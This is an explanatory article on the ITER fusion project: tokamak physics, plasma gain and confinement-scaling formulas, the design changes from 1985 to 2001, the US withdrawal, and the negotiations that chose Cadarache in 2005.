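# ITER: an international fusion megaproject built before its physics was complete

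## How a tokamak works and what ITER is meant to show

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building at Cadarache in southern France. Banks (2024), in *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, traces the project to 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit to develop fusion energy. The partners founded the ITER Organization by treaty in 2006 and began assembling the machine in 2020. ITER will not generate electricity. Its main purpose is to show that magnets can hold a ring of hydrogen at 150 million °C while fusion in the ring releases ten times the power that the heaters put in. The project's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, gives 2044 as the date for that result.

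### The reaction and what it demands

Fusion joins two light nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. ITER will fuse two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium (one proton and one neutron) and tritium (one proton and two neutrons). The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) gives the usual reason for this choice, that the reaction is the easiest to achieve. It produces a helium nucleus (also called an alpha particle), a free neutron and 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The neutron carries four fifths of the energy (14.1 MeV) and the helium nucleus one fifth (3.5 MeV). The two particles fly apart with equal and opposite momentum, so they share the energy in inverse proportion to their masses. The neutron has a quarter of the helium nucleus's mass and therefore gets four times the energy.

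Much of the machine's design follows from that ratio. The neutron has no electric charge, so magnets cannot hold it. It escapes at once and deposits its energy in the surrounding structure, where a power station would use the heat to raise steam. The helium nucleus is charged, so it stays inside and heats the fuel through collisions. Only a fifth of the fusion power therefore helps to keep the fuel hot.

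The fuel has to be very hot because nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide fast enough. At such temperatures, electrons come loose from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma. The plasma must also be dense enough for nuclei to collide often, and it must hold its heat. Physicists measure how well it holds heat by the energy confinement time, which is the plasma's stored energy divided by the rate at which it loses energy.

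The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 how these quantities combine, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, rebuild the argument. In a steady plasma the heat going in equals the heat coming out:

$$P_{\text{ext}} + P_{\alpha} = P_{\text{rad}} + \frac{3nTV}{\tau_E}$$

The left side shows the external heating and the heating by helium nuclei. The right side shows the power lost as radiation and the power lost by conduction, where n is the density, T the temperature, V the volume and τ_E the confinement time. Helium heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density, so their ratio depends only on temperature. Below 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV), about 50 million °C, radiation removes more heat than the helium nuclei supply, however good the insulation. Above that temperature, whether helium heating can offset all the losses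 depends on conduction. Conduction losses grow only in proportion to density, so doubling the density helps as much as doubling the confinement time.

Temperature can't be traded off against the other two quantities in this way, so the "triple product" of all three can mislead when quoted as a single score, as Wurzel and Hsu (2025) show in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The highest triple product of any tokamak belongs to TFTR, an American machine at Princeton, which reached it in the mid-1990s with ions at more than 40 keV. Fusion power in that experiment was 16% of the heating power. JET, a European machine in England, reached 63% in 1997 with a lower triple product.

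In the same tables, JET's 1997 plasma has a central temperature of 28 keV, a density of 0.33 × 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre and a confinement time of about half a second. The projected figures for ITER are 20 keV, 1 × 10²⁰ and 3.7 seconds. ITER therefore needs three times JET's density and, above all, seven times its confinement time, but it does not need a hotter plasma.

### The machine, part by part

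A tokamak insulates its plasma with magnetic fields. Charged particles spiral along field lines and do not easily cross them, so the tokamak runs the lines around a ring to keep the particles off the walls. This field is not enough on its own, because it is stronger on the inner side of the ring than the outer, and the difference makes particles drift outward. The tokamak therefore drives a current through the plasma, which creates a second field that loops the short way around the ring. The combined field lines wind around the ring like the stripes on a barber's pole, and the drifts largely cancel.

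Eighteen D-shaped toroidal field coils produce the main field. Each is 17 metres tall and 9 metres wide and weighs 330 tonnes, according to ITER's *Magnets* page. The field reaches 11.8 tesla at the coils and 5.3 tesla in the middle of the plasma. The central solenoid, a stack of six coils 13 metres high, stands in the hole of the ring. The solenoid and the plasma act as the two halves of a transformer, so a changing current in the solenoid induces a current of 15 million amperes in the plasma. Since the solenoid's current cannot keep changing indefinitely, ITER's main experiments run in pulses of 300 to 500 seconds. Six poloidal field coils, horizontal rings up to 24 metres across, shape the plasma and keep it away from the walls. All these coils are superconductors and work at about −269 °C, a few metres from the hottest part of the plasma.

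The vacuum vessel, a double-walled steel ring 19.4 metres across and 11.4 metres high, sits inside the magnets. It keeps air out and is the first barrier against a release of radioactive material. According to ITER's *Blanket* page, 440 modules with a total surface of 600 square metres line the vessel. Each module has a thick steel block that stops neutrons before they reach the vessel and the coils, and a detachable front panel that faces the plasma. Together, the panels form the first wall.

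The divertor, at the bottom of the vessel, is the exhaust. The magnetic field steers escaping heat and spent helium, which would otherwise dilute the fuel, onto the divertor's tungsten targets. According to ITER's *Divertor* page, the targets receive 10 megawatts of heat per square metre in steady operation and 20 in slow surges. For comparison, ITER (2013) listed a maximum of 1.5 for the core of a fission reactor and 0.3 for the wall of a coal- or oil-fired boiler.

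The plasma current also heats the plasma, as a current heats a wire, but the plasma's resistance falls as it warms. ITER's *External heating systems* page says this heating reaches its limit at 10 to 15 million °C, a tenth of what ITER needs. Three other systems will supply the remaining heat. Two injectors will deliver 33 megawatts by firing beams of fast, uncharged atoms, which can pass through the magnetic field and then give up their energy in collisions. Microwaves at 170 gigahertz will heat the electrons, with 40 megawatts at first and 60 or more later, and radio waves will heat the ions with up to 20 megawatts. The total is well above the 50 megawatts of the headline goal because getting a plasma up to temperature takes more power than keeping it there.

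### H-mode, edge bursts and disruptions

When the heating passes a threshold, a tokamak plasma can jump into a high-confinement state, or H-mode. Turbulence near the edge dies down, a steep pressure gradient forms there, and the plasma holds its heat about twice as well. ITER's plan for a tenfold gain depends on H-mode.

The drawback of the steep edge is that pressure builds up there until the edge gives way and throws a burst of heat and particles at the wall. The pressure then starts to build again. Physicists call each burst an edge-localised mode, or ELM. ITER will have 27 coils inside the vessel to disturb the magnetic field at the edge just enough to prevent these bursts.

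A disruption is worse, because the plasma loses confinement altogether and dumps its energy and current into the machine within milliseconds. The collapsing current can also accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light, and these "runaway" electrons can strike and melt a small patch of wall. ITER's defence is a set of 27 injectors that fire shattered pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon into a failing plasma so that its energy leaves more evenly.

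### Plasma gain and the burning plasma

The standard score for a fusion experiment is the plasma gain, Q: fusion power divided by the external heating power delivered to the plasma. (Engineering gain, a separate quantity, compares the electricity a plant makes with the electricity it uses.) Q also determines how much of the heating the plasma does for itself. One fifth of the fusion power stays behind with the helium nuclei, so

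$$P_{\alpha} = \frac{P_{\text{fusion}}}{5} = \frac{Q\,P_{\text{ext}}}{5}$$

and the plasma's own share of all heating is

$$\frac{P_{\alpha}}{P_{\alpha}+P_{\text{ext}}} = \frac{Q/5}{Q/5+1} = \frac{Q}{Q+5}$$

Fusion supplies one sixth of the plasma's heating at Q = 1, which physicists call scientific breakeven, half at Q = 5, and two thirds at Q = 10. At Q = 10, ITER's 50 megawatts of external heating would produce 500 megawatts of fusion power, of which 100 would stay in the plasma as heat. The table applies the formula to the best results of earlier tokamaks, using the gains that Wurzel and Hsu list.

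| Case | Plasma gain Q | Share of heating from the plasma's own helium |
|---|---|---|
| TFTR, 1994 | 0.28 | 5% |
| JET, 2023 | 0.37 | 7% |
| JET, 1997 | 0.63 | 11% |
| Breakeven | 1 | 17% |
| Equal self-heating and external heating | 5 | 50% |
| ITER's main goal | 10 | 67% |

The formula assumes that the plasma absorbs all the external power and keeps every helium nucleus until it has slowed down. Neither assumption is quite true, but the errors are small compared with the gap between 11% and 67%.

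ITER defines a burning plasma as one that supplies at least half of its own heating, which means a Q of 5 or more. TFTR and JET are the only tokamaks that have produced significant fusion power, and neither came close to that. Their operators controlled how much heat went into the plasma and roughly where, but most of that control is lost in a burning plasma. A hotter core makes more helium nuclei, which heat the core further, and these fast nuclei can also set off instabilities. *Introduction to Stability and Turbulent Transport in Magnetic Confinement Fusion Plasmas* (2025) notes that theorists have no experiment against which to check their account of this coupling.

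The National Ignition Facility in California, which crushes fuel pellets with lasers, started a self-spreading burn in 2021 and reached a gain of 4.13 in April 2025. ITER's website therefore goes too far in calling ITER the first burning-plasma device in the world. But each of the California facility's burns lasts less than a nanosecond and reveals little about how to hold a burning plasma in a magnetic field for minutes.

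### The goals and the size

ITER's first goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for 300 to 500 seconds. A 300-second pulse at that power would release about 2,000 times the 69 megajoules that JET produced in its record 2023 shot. ITER is also meant to run at a gain of at least 5 in longer pulses, of 1,000 and then 3,000 seconds, relying on the solenoid less or not at all.

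ITER is also meant to show that reactor technologies such as superconducting magnets, remote maintenance, heat exhaust and tritium handling work together in one machine. Some wall modules will test ways to breed tritium from lithium, since a power plant would have to make its own supply. A simpler device could produce a physics result alone, and much of ITER's complexity comes from the aim of testing everything at once.

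The machine will weigh 23,000 tonnes and stand about 30 metres high and 30 metres wide. According to ITER's *Vacuum Vessel* page, the plasma will be a ring with a radius of 6.2 metres and a volume of 840 cubic metres, six times that of the largest tokamak now running. Barabaschi gives two reasons for the size. Only a large plasma could hold its heat long enough with the magnet materials available to the designers, and a large machine spreads the exhaust over more surface.

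### What nobody knew when governments committed

When the members signed the treaty, several questions about this plasma were unanswered, and most still are. One was whether confinement would be as good at ITER's scale as smaller machines suggested. *First global gyrokinetic profile predictions of ITER burning plasma* (2025) compares two ways of simulating the main experiment. One gives 130 megawatts of helium heating and a gain of 12.2, and the other gives 90 megawatts and a gain of 8.5. By the formula above, these gains mean self-heating of 71% and 63%, so both methods predict a burning plasma, but only the first predicts that ITER will meet its target gain.

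Some surprises could also be good. In the simulations of *How Fusion-Born Alpha Particles Suppress Microturbulence in Burning Plasmas* (2026), fast helium nuclei excite waves in the plasma, the waves strengthen flows that break up turbulence, and the calmer plasma gets hotter and makes more helium. This loop raises self-heating by 18 to 25%. No present tokamak can confirm it because it operates only when external heating no longer dominates.

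Edge bursts and disruptions were a second worry, because both become more dangerous as the stored energy grows. Two decades after the treaty, *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026) was still adding four pieces of physics to the disruption model. It treats hydrogen and deuterium-tritium plasmas separately, since only the deuterium-tritium case includes runaway electrons that start from nuclear processes. A defence that works in ITER's early hydrogen experiments will therefore face a harder test in deuterium-tritium plasmas. Under the 2024 plan, according to *Thermal resilience of the ITER tungsten first wall to runaway electron impact* (2025), ITER will start with a temporary wall that has no water cooling, to leave a margin for uncontrolled events while operators learn to prevent them.

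Exhaust heat is another problem. At full power, about 150 megawatts of heat will leave the plasma, not counting the energy carried by neutrons. Averaged over the 600 square metres of the blanket, that is a quarter of a megawatt per square metre, about the load on a boiler wall. The magnetic field concentrates much of this heat on narrow strips of the divertor, where the load is 40 to 80 times that average. Barabaschi expects ITER to handle this heat if the edge bursts are under control, but writes that decades of research have not yet produced robust solutions for a power-producing reactor.

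The remaining unsolved problem was what to make the wall from, because every candidate material has a serious fault. Beryllium, the original choice for the first wall, is toxic and melts easily. Tungsten withstands far more heat, but it lowers ITER's gain at about a thousandth of the concentration in the plasma that beryllium does. The ITER Organization switched to tungsten in 2023, seventeen years after the treaty.

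## 1985 to 2001: two designs and the formula that sized them

American and Soviet physicists had been sketching a joint reactor for seven years before the Geneva summit. *Project Genesis and Evolution* (Spears, Casci and colleagues, 2026) traces the effort to a 1973 meeting in Washington, where Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev wanted something their countries could do together. From 1978, teams from the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan met in Vienna a few times a year to work on INTOR, a paper design for an international tokamak. The workshops got everyone to use the same assumptions, but nobody had the authority to settle a design. By 1983 each partner was setting up a team to plan its own next machine, and the designs differed widely. The major radius (the distance from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma) was 3 metres in the American design and 6.3 metres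 in the Soviet one. Some European physicists thought that only a 7.5-metre machine would be certain to reach its goal.

Evgeny Velikhov, deputy director of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, saw that INTOR was not leading to a joint design and proposed a new project. Reagan and Gorbachev took up the idea in Geneva on 19–21 November 1985. Their joint statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. According to ITER's *Third of the way there* (2025), fusion was the last item on a long list that also included more television coverage of sport. The statement named no machine, site or budget.

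### From a 6-metre concept to an 8-metre machine

Between 1988 and 1991, 40 to 50 engineers from the four partners worked together in Garching, near Munich, for several months each summer and winter. Their conceptual design had a major radius of 6 metres, a plasma current of 22 million amperes (MA) and a fusion power of 1,000 megawatts. It was meant to reach ignition, the point at which helium nuclei supply all the heat the plasma needs. Operators could then switch off the external heaters, which would make the plasma gain, Q, infinite.

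The team estimated that construction would cost $6 billion in 1989 prices, including research, and that operation and experiments would bring the total to $13.1 billion. It kept these figures confidential so that the governments could hear them first. The American government, which left the project eight years later, was the most worried about cost, as Spears and colleagues note.

The partners signed an agreement for the engineering design in 1992 and set up teams in San Diego, Garching and Naka, Japan. They also replaced the four-member board of directors with a single director, Paul-Henri Rebut, who had worked on JET from conception to operation. The governments wanted pulses of at least 1,000 seconds, which called for a somewhat larger machine. According to *ITER Design Evolution and Technology Maturation* (Spears, Chiocchio and colleagues, 2026), Rebut went further and argued for a "thermonuclear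 furnace" with enough margin to make ignition more certain. The radius grew to 8.1 metres and the fusion power to 1,500 megawatts. To limit the cost, Rebut cut the external heating to 50 megawatts.

The next director, Robert Aymar, doubled the heating again so that the plasma could enter H-mode, and reduced the current from 24 to 21 MA. The radius, current and power then stayed the same until the final report of 1998. In 1995 the team estimated that ignition would probably last 1,000 seconds without external heating, and would certainly do so with 50 megawatts.

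Contemporary reports gave different costs for this machine. Physics World's *American hesitation puts ITER in limbo* (1998) gave $10 billion, and Nuclear Engineering International about $6 billion. If the lower figure was in 1989 prices, like the conceptual estimate, inflation to 1996 would raise it to about $7.6 billion. That would account for less than half of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences in what each figure included.

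### The turbulence dispute

The ITER team forecast confinement by fitting a formula to measurements from existing tokamaks and extending it to a larger one. Michael Kotschenreuther and William Dorland, physicists at the University of Texas, thought this method was unsafe. With colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere, they instead simulated the turbulence that carries heat out of a plasma. They began warning ITER officials in March 1995, and the dispute became public in December 1996 when *Science* ran an article headlined "Turbulence May Sink Titanic Reactor".

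Kotschenreuther, Dorland and colleagues simulated plasma turbulence in *First Principles Calculations of Tokamak Energy Transport*. In their simulations, turbulence is weak until the temperature falls too steeply from the centre of the plasma to the edge. Beyond a critical slope, the turbulence grows quickly and carries off heat until the slope returns to the critical value. Physicists call such a plasma stiff. The critical slope is a fixed percentage drop per centimetre, so doubling the temperature at the edge also doubles it at the centre. The model agreed well with data from four large tokamaks, giving slopes that averaged 1.08 times the measured ones, with a scatter of 0.17.

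A stiff core makes the whole forecast depend on the edge. In H-mode, the temperature at the top of the pedestal, a thin, steep layer at the edge, sets the temperature of everything inside it. Kotschenreuther and colleagues compared this layer to the film of slow water along the wall of a pipe, which governs the drag on the whole flow. Trends measured in small pipes hold in larger ones only until the film becomes thinner than the roughness of the wall, and they expected something similar in ITER. In seven tokamaks with edge temperatures from 30 to 1,500 electronvolts (eV), the width of the layer followed the radius of the spirals that particles trace around field lines. Relative to the size of the machine, those spirals would be five to ten times smaller in ITER. Pressure can rise only so steeply before the edge becomes unstable, so a thinner layer would mean a lower pressure at the top of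 the pedestal.

The weak point of the argument was how low the pedestal would be. Kotschenreuther and colleagues wrote that nobody could predict its height from theory because the physics of the edge was too complicated. They therefore assumed that edge stability would limit the height and that the density inside the pedestal was flat, and they chose a fairly generous constant for the stability limit. This gave a confinement time of about 3.4 seconds, compared with 6 in ITER's design report. ITER would achieve about the same time in L-mode, the ordinary low-confinement state, and they put the gain there at about 1. To illustrate the difficulty, they supposed an edge temperature of 300 eV. ITER's centre would then have to be 50 times hotter than its edge, which requires a temperature slope they found only in plasmas with poor confinement.

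*Media Event* (1996), an irritated response in the fusion community newsletter Fusion Program Notes, collects the replies. Marshall Rosenbluth, ITER's chief scientist, called the theory "a remarkable intellectual achievement". J. G. Cordey, who chaired ITER's expert group on confinement, called its fits to the data "statistically questionable". David Baldwin of General Atomics, an American company that runs a tokamak, made the most specific criticism. He said the model did not describe how electrons lose energy and gave the wrong temperature and density at the edge of existing machines. The second failing was serious because the forecast depended on the edge, but it did not help the ITER team much, because their formula had no model of the edge.

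The US Energy Department had meanwhile asked its fusion advisers to review the design, and Dorland and Kotschenreuther both served on the physics subpanel. Conn, Baldwin and colleagues (1997), in *Review of the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) Detailed Design Report*, called the 6-second forecast optimistic. Most of the experiments behind it had run at lower densities and well above the heating threshold for H-mode, whereas ITER would run close to the density limit and the H-mode threshold. The design report gave an uncertainty of 30% either way, but the panel thought 50% was more appropriate, which meant a confinement time between 3 and 9 seconds and a gain anywhere from about 4 to ignition. That range included the 3.4 seconds from Texas, though the panel did not adopt the turbulence model because physicists had not agreed on its validity. The panel concluded that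 ignition was a reasonable possibility but not assured, and that the engineering was a sound basis for negotiating construction.

Nobody built the 8.1-metre machine, so no experiment can settle who was right about it. Physicists still accept that the core is stiff. *Turbulence & Transport in Magnetic Fusion Plasmas*, a later talk from the Princeton laboratory, lists stiffness and sensitivity to the edge among the field's results, along with worries about the 1996 design. The edge estimate looks too pessimistic for the ITER now under construction. *First global gyrokinetic profile predictions of ITER burning plasma*, the 2025 simulation that predicted a gain of 12.2, takes its edge pressure of 130 kilopascals from EPED, a model that estimates the pedestal from stability limits. At ITER's planned density, that pressure corresponds to a temperature of about 4,000 eV, and the centre needs to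 be only about five times hotter. But the simulation still takes the edge as an input, as Kotschenreuther and Dorland did, and there is no tokamak of ITER's size to check it in.

### Why the United States left

The engineering agreement expired on 21 July 1998. Europe, Japan and Russia had already signed a three-year extension, and the US Energy Department wanted to sign too, but both houses of Congress objected. In September the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed for one year only. *ITER Plans to Move Forward* (Fusion Program Notes, 1998) reported from an October meeting in Yokohama that the US had suspended its participation because Congress had provided no money. The US finished closing down its ITER work in September 1999 and stayed out until 2003.

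Cost seems to have mattered most. Each of the four partners was to pay an equal share, so the American share of a $10 billion machine would have been $2.5 billion, or $210 million to $250 million a year over the 10 to 12 years of construction given in *Build the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor?*. The entire American fusion budget for 1998 was $229 million, according to the American Institute of Physics. Conn and colleagues had written in 1997 that a full 25% share was unlikely. The American objection to the price also predated the public row over turbulence. Fusion Program Notes dates an American proposal to halve the project's cost to January 1996, eleven months before the *Science* article.

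A lower price did not persuade Congress. The extension would have cost the United States only $12 million in its first year, and the partners had already agreed to look for a cheaper design. AIP reported that the House committee rejected that design too, which it called "ITER-Lite". Members may have feared that a small commitment would turn into a large one, and some doubted that a big tokamak was the right thing to build. The Senate committee wanted a broader review of which fusion technologies the country should pursue before the Energy Department committed to any new machine. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the White House budget office was telling fusion managers to concentrate on science and leave engineering aside.

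The turbulence dispute probably strengthened these doubts, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause. The government's reviewers had examined the physics, widened the error bars and still recommended negotiations. The department that knew most about the dispute was trying to stay in the project.

The effect of the end of the Cold War is harder to judge. Reagan and Gorbachev had wanted a joint project partly as a sign of better relations, and by 1998 no American president needed one for that purpose. But the United States signed the engineering agreement in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved in December 1991, so losing the diplomatic motive was not enough on its own to make the United States leave. More likely, it left the project without a powerful political defender when the time came to pay for it.

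### Half the price, without ignition

The remaining partners told the design team to aim for about half the previous cost. They also relaxed the technical objectives, since economies alone could not have halved the cost of the old machine. Matsumoto, Barabaschi and Murakami (2000), in *Prediction of Performance in ITER-FEAT*, compared the 1998 machine with a smaller one and fixed the new dimensions using more conservative assumptions about the physics. The team finished the design in July 2001, and Banks puts its cost at €5 billion.

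| | Conceptual design | 1998 design | 2001 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major radius | 6.0 m | 8.1 m | 6.2 m |
| Minor radius (half the plasma's width) | 2.15 m | 2.8 m | 2.0 m |
| Plasma current | 22 MA | 21 MA | 15 MA |
| Fusion power | 1,000 MW | 1,500 MW | 500 MW |
| Pulse length | over 200 s | over 1,000 s | 300–500 s |
| Neutron power on the wall | 1 MW/m² | 1 MW/m² | 0.5 MW/m² |
| Main goal | ignition | ignition | Q = 10 |

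The plasma shrank from roughly 2,000 cubic metres to 840. The new goal was a gain of at least 10, with "ignition not precluded", as ITER put it. That phrase had some basis, since charts from EFDA, then the European fusion agency, include a case with a current of 17 MA and a gain of 50, though it also assumes good confinement.

Giving up ignition limited the physics research less than it might seem. At a gain of 10 the plasma still provides two thirds of its own heating, and Conn and colleagues had written in 1997 that a long pulse at that gain would count as a scientific success. The larger loss was in testing materials and components. The target for the average neutron dose to the wall fell from 1 megawatt-year per square metre in the 1998 design to 0.3 in the 2001 design.

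### The confinement formula

The 2001 machine owes its size largely to a formula with the name IPB98(y,2), which an international expert group recommended for ITER's design in 1998. (The 8.1-metre machine relied on earlier formulas of the same type.) It gives the energy confinement time of an H-mode plasma with edge bursts:

$$\tau_E = 0.0562\; I^{0.93}\, B^{0.15}\, n^{0.41}\, P^{-0.69}\, R^{1.97}\, \kappa^{0.78}\, \varepsilon^{0.58}\, M^{0.19}$$

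The table defines each term and works out its contribution for ITER.

| Term | Meaning | ITER's value | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | plasma current, in MA | 15 | 12.41 |
| B | magnetic field in the plasma, in tesla | 5.3 | 1.28 |
| n | average density, in 10¹⁹ particles per m³ | 10 | 2.57 |
| P | power lost from the plasma, in MW | 87 | 0.0459 |
| R | major radius, in metres | 6.2 | 36.4 |
| κ | elongation (height relative to width) | 1.7 | 1.51 |
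| ε | minor radius divided by major radius | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| M | average mass of the fuel nuclei, in hydrogen masses | 2.5 | 1.19 |

Multiplying all the factors and the constant 0.0562 gives 3.6 seconds. The 87 megawatts is the plasma's 40 megawatts of external heating plus 80 from helium nuclei, minus about 33 that the core radiates away. *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* gives 3.7 seconds for the same heating.

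The formula is a regression fitted to 1,310 measurements from nine tokamaks, not a result derived from plasma theory. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the exponents are the slopes of a linear fit in eight variables. Doubling the radius nearly quadruples the confinement time, while doubling the heating cuts it by almost 40%, because stronger heating makes the plasma more turbulent. The magnetic field has little direct effect, but a stronger field allows more current in a machine of the same size. Designers of compact high-field tokamaks use the formula too. Reducing the radius from 8.1 to 6.2 metres and the current from 21 to 15 MA cuts the confinement time by more than half at equal power, which shows why the cheaper machine could not keep ignition as its goal.

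ITER lies well outside the data. Its radius is twice that of the largest tokamak in the fit, and the longest confinement time in the database is about 1.2 seconds, a third of what ITER needs. The exponents are also less certain than they look. Large machines also tend to have large currents and strong fields, so the data can't fully separate the effects of size, current and field. Different combinations of exponents fit the existing machines almost equally well but diverge when extended to ITER. *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* gives a 95% range of 28% either side of the forecast.

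### What a 20% shortfall does to the gain

An error of this size matters because a fusion plasma amplifies it. At ITER's temperatures, fusion power grows roughly as the square of the plasma's pressure, so if confinement is 20% worse and nothing else changes, the plasma holds 20% less energy and produces 36% less fusion power. The gain drops from 10 to 6.4. But less fusion also means less helium heating, which lowers the pressure and the fusion power further.

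To find where this ends, let H be the actual confinement time as a fraction of the formula's value at the same power. Stored energy is the lost power multiplied by the confinement time, so it varies as H × P^0.31, and fusion power as its square. Total heating is the external power multiplied by (1 + Q/5), a factor of 3 at the target gain. With density and external heating fixed, this gives

$$Q = 10\,H^2\left(\frac{1+Q/5}{3}\right)^{0.62}$$

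| Confinement relative to the formula (H) | Plasma gain (Q) |
|---|---|
| 0.72 (bottom of the 95% range) | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 |
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 14 |
| 1.28 (top of the 95% range) | 25 |

A 20% shortfall in confinement thus halves the gain and leaves ITER at the threshold of a burning plasma. The calculation treats radiation as a fixed share of the losses. If the core kept radiating 33 megawatts while the fusion power fell, the gain would be nearer 4. Operators could recover some of the lost gain by raising the density or current, but both have limits. Conversely, 10% better confinement would raise the gain to 14.

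### What newer data and simulations predict

The regressions have become less favourable since 2001. *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* (Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues) added measurements from JET and ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, taken after both had replaced their carbon walls with metal ones. This made the database more relevant to ITER, which will also have metal walls. *H-Mode Confinement in Tokamaks with Fully Metallic Walls* (Verdoolaege and Hall, 2023) gives the resulting forecast for ITER as 2.90 seconds, with an uncertainty of 0.46 seconds, which is about 20% below the old formula's prediction. By the relation above, this means a gain of about 5, or between 3 and 8 allowing for the stated uncertainty.

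The main change is in the effect of size. In the old formula confinement grows almost as the square of the radius, and in the new one only slightly faster than the radius itself. This would be bad news for any project whose strategy is to build large. Verdoolaege and Hall traced the change to a fairly small group of plasmas in which particles collide unusually often. ITER's hot plasma will have few collisions, so there is a case for leaving that group out, and the exponent for size then returns to 2.0. One might expect the forecast to recover as well, but it doesn't. With ITER's values the refitted formula gives about 2.8 seconds, because other exponents change at the same time. (Its published constant is rounded, so anything from 2.6 to 3.0 is possible.)

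Better statistical methods have not removed the difficulty. In *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on the updated database and tested them on plasmas with higher currents, powers or sizes than those in the training set. An ordinary network was the most accurate within the range of its training data but became erratic outside it. Predictions outside that range were more reliable when the network only corrected a conventional formula, but Wang and colleagues stress that no such method can make up for machines missing from the data. They also cite experiments on ST40, a small British tokamak, in which confinement rose steeply with the magnetic field up to 0.8 tesla and then hardly at all, a pattern that a formula with one exponent for the field cannot reproduce.

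Some of the missing information is at the plasma's edge, as the 1996 critics argued. *The effect of separatrix density and PFC material on H-mode confinement* (2024) fits the confinement of ASDEX Upgrade plasmas using variables that include the density at the plasma's boundary, which IPB98(y,2) leaves out. The fit predicts confinement to within roughly 10 to 15% for six plasmas on DIII-D, an American machine whose data it did not use.

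Turbulence simulations once produced the most pessimistic forecast, but they now predict better performance than the regressions do. *Prediction of Performance and Turbulence in ITER Burning Plasmas* (2024) used 70 large simulations to find a steady state for the main experiment, with 498 megawatts of fusion power and a gain of 9.4. The two results from 2025 were gains of 8.5 and 12.2, so the simulated gains fall on both sides of the target.

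These numbers depend more on the old uncertainties than they appear to. The simulation with a gain of 12.2 computes only the inner 60% of the plasma's radius, and its result also depends on how the current is distributed. If the field lines in the core all wind at nearly the same pitch, a further instability appears and confinement could get worse. Detailed modelling has also not always been much more accurate than the formula on existing machines. In *Elevating zero dimensional global scaling predictions to self-consistent theory-based simulations* (2023), a theory-based model's confinement times differed from the measured ones by 19% on average, compared with 22% for IPB98(y,2). If ITER's confinement time fell short of the prediction by either amount, its gain would drop by about half.

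## 2001 to 2006: the site contest, the treaty and payment in components

Canada, Europe, Japan and Russia began negotiating in November 2001 over where to build the smaller machine and how to share its cost. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), China and the United States joined the talks in February 2003, South Korea joined in June, Canada withdrew that December, and India joined in December 2005.

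The Asian newcomers joined a project whose design was already complete. South Korea's science minister applied by letter on 30 May 2003, and *Korea Joins ITER Negotiations* (2003) quotes the offer of a "substantial contribution" comparable to what some of the others were planning. The country accepted the design, the cost estimate and everything the others had agreed so far, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Korea offers participation in the ITER fusion experiment* (2003). The Asia Business Daily's *Korean ITER Business Entity Secures Additional ITER Power Supply System Contract* describes Korea as a latecomer to fusion that joined to catch up quickly. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, noted that Korea's nuclear power industry, which supplied 40% of the country's electricity, was reorganising part of its research for ITER. Latecomers could do little to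 change the design, so making parts for the machine was probably the best way left for them to learn.

China's delegation first took part at a meeting in St Petersburg. In its report on that meeting, the European Commission (2003) already expected components to form the main part of each party's contribution. India was the last to join, at a meeting on Jeju Island, Korea. According to the ITER parties' *Joint Press Release Twelfth ITER Negotiation Meeting* (2005), the project then represented over half of the world's population.

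India's arrival also changed the cost shares. Europe had agreed to pay 50% and the five others 10% each, so India's 10% brought the total to 110%. The negotiators scaled the shares down to five elevenths (about 45.5%) for Europe and one eleventh (9.1%) for each of the other six members. They kept the surplus 10% as a reserve, which the members would pay only if the ITER Council agreed unanimously.

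### Cadarache or Rokkasho

In December 2003 ministers met in Reston, Virginia, to choose between two sites. Europe offered Cadarache, home of the continent's largest energy research centre, and Japan offered Rokkasho, an industrial site with a long nuclear history in the north of its main island. China and Russia backed Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States backed Rokkasho. According to the ITER Organization's *20 years ago, the ITER site decision*, each camp tried to win over a member of the other. Even a four-to-two majority would have helped little, since the project could hardly overrule two of its six funders. The ministers called both sites excellent and asked for more studies.

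Critics of Cadarache cited the risk of earthquakes and the 100 kilometres between the site and the port where the largest components would arrive. But Nuclear Engineering International reported in late 2004 that observers mostly attributed the opposition to political grudges. France had opposed the United States' invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

In November 2004 Europe put pressure on Japan by suggesting that it could build ITER with only China and Russia, but it also improved its offer by proposing a "privileged partnership" with Japan. Japan had already proposed in writing in September what the host should give the losing party. The ITER parties' resulting *Joint Paper* (2005), dated 5 May 2005, refers only to a "Host" and a "non-Host". Neither side had to give up its site to agree on the terms, and each had some reason to make them generous to the loser because it might lose the contest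 itself.

The neutral wording may also explain why France and Japan contradicted each other in public that week. CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting* reports that a French statement said a conclusion was close, while a Japanese official, Toichi Sakata, told reporters that nobody had decided on a site. By the end of the month, AFP's *Japan sets concessions to give breakthrough reactor project to EU* (2005) relayed a newspaper report that Japan would give way if it received money to upgrade an existing fusion centre and a new centre for reactor design. The six parties met in Moscow on 28 June 2005 and unanimously chose Cadarache.

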